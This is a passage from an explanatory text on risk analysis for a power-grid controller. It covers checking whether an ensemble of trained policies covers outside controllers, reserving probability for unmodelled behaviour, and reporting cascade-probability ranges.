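After completing the ensemble, the modeller can obtain a controller from a team that had no part in building it. One way to check whether the ensemble covers this controller is to count the states in which at least one member takes the same action. Suppose an ensemble of ten does this in 130 of 200 emergency states. For comparison, the modeller leaves out each member in turn and counts the states in which at least one of the other nine takes its action. If the average is 190, the ensemble is missing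 something, and the modeller can look for it in the 70 states where no member matched the outside controller.

The modeller can also run the outside controller in the cascade simulation. If it came from the same policy distribution as the ten ensemble members, it would have a one-in-11 chance of producing a higher cascade probability than all of them, so one such result is weak evidence of a problem. Under the same assumption, the chance that controllers from three independent teams would all rank above the ten members is one in 286.

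Passing this test is less informative than failing it. Even if half of all outside controllers would fall outside the ensemble's range, a single one still has a 50% chance of falling inside it. With four controllers, the chance that all fall inside is about 6%. Entries to RTE's competitions would be good candidates for the test because the teams made very different design choices. But the teams all built their agents for the same simulator, so passing with these entries would provide no evidence about that simulator's errors. To look for those errors, the modeller needs to check the cascade simulator against records of real outages and see whether it reproduces the order in which lines tripped.

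There seems to be no record of how often a policy ensemble for a grid would pass such tests.

### Reserving probability for behaviour that no member shows

Some shared errors will remain after all these checks. The modeller can allow for them by reserving a probability r for the possibility that the controller behaves in a way that no member shows. If m is the ensemble's estimate and u is the cascade probability under unmodelled behaviour, the overall probability is

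p = (1 − r)m + ru.

Suppose that the ensemble gives 0.01, the modeller reserves 2%, and a cascade has a probability of 0.6 under unmodelled behaviour. Then

p = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0098 + 0.0120 = 0.0218.

The reserve contributes 0.012, or 55% of the total. With these values of m and u, it accounts for more than half of the risk whenever r exceeds 1.6%. Better estimates of m therefore have a limited effect. If further training runs showed that m was 0.005, the total would fall only to 0.0169.

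Including the reserve is easier to defend than leaving it out, even though an invented number, r, then determines most of the answer. Leaving it out amounts to setting r to zero, which is also a judgment.

The value of u also needs some support, which the modeller can get by running the cascade simulation with a controller that never acts, one that acts at random and one trained to cause cascades. The last gives a rough upper limit for u. Unmodelled behaviour may be harmless, so u should average over harmless and harmful possibilities.

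#### Where the 2% could come from

One source is the ensemble itself. If 48 trained policies all show familiar kinds of behaviour, the Bayesian estimate used earlier for failure-free episodes gives a probability of 1/(48 + 2), or 2%, that the next policy will show an unfamiliar kind. This estimate covers only behaviour that the same training recipes can produce, so it leaves out the shared errors that are the main reason for the reserve.

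Coverage tests are more relevant. If one outside controller in 50 behaved unlike every member of an ensemble, 2% would be a reasonable estimate of the failure rate. But a modeller will probably have only a handful of such tests, and five passes out of five are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

That leaves expert judgment. The modeller could ask several engineers separately how many of 100 controllers approved in this way would do something that no ensemble member does. Asking before they see the ensemble's results would be sensible, because a narrow spread might make them too confident.

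The controller's log can later change the weight reserved for unmodelled behaviour. Suppose the modeller represents this behaviour as an extra ensemble member that starts with a weight of 2% and gives each of 73 switching actions the same probability. With the 5% noise model described earlier, one logged action that no ordinary member would choose raises that weight to 29%, and a second raises it to 89%. A log with few emergencies should leave the weight almost unchanged.

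Emergencies without a cascade are better evidence. If unmodelled behaviour causes a cascade in 60% of comparable events, five such events without a cascade reduce the reserve from 2% to about 0.02%. A large reserve therefore makes most sense for a new controller, or for storms more severe than any it has operated in.

#### Reporting a range

The reserve is a guess, so a figure such as 0.0218 is too precise. The table shows the overall cascade probability for an ensemble estimate of 0.01 and several values of r and u.

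| Reserve r | u = 0.1 | u = 0.6 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 2% | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.109 |

If the engineers' answers for r run from 0.5% to 10% and the modeller is fairly comfortable with u = 0.6, a reasonable summary is "about 2%, and plausibly between 1% and 7%". This range comes from different assumptions, not sampling error, so it is not a confidence interval. The ensemble's standard error, 0.0064 in the ten-policy example, measures the separate uncertainty in m.

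The modeller should also report m, r and u separately, because readers may know things about the reserve that the modeller does not. For example, a protection engineer who knows that the real relays trip after ten minutes would replace the 2% with a number close to 100%.
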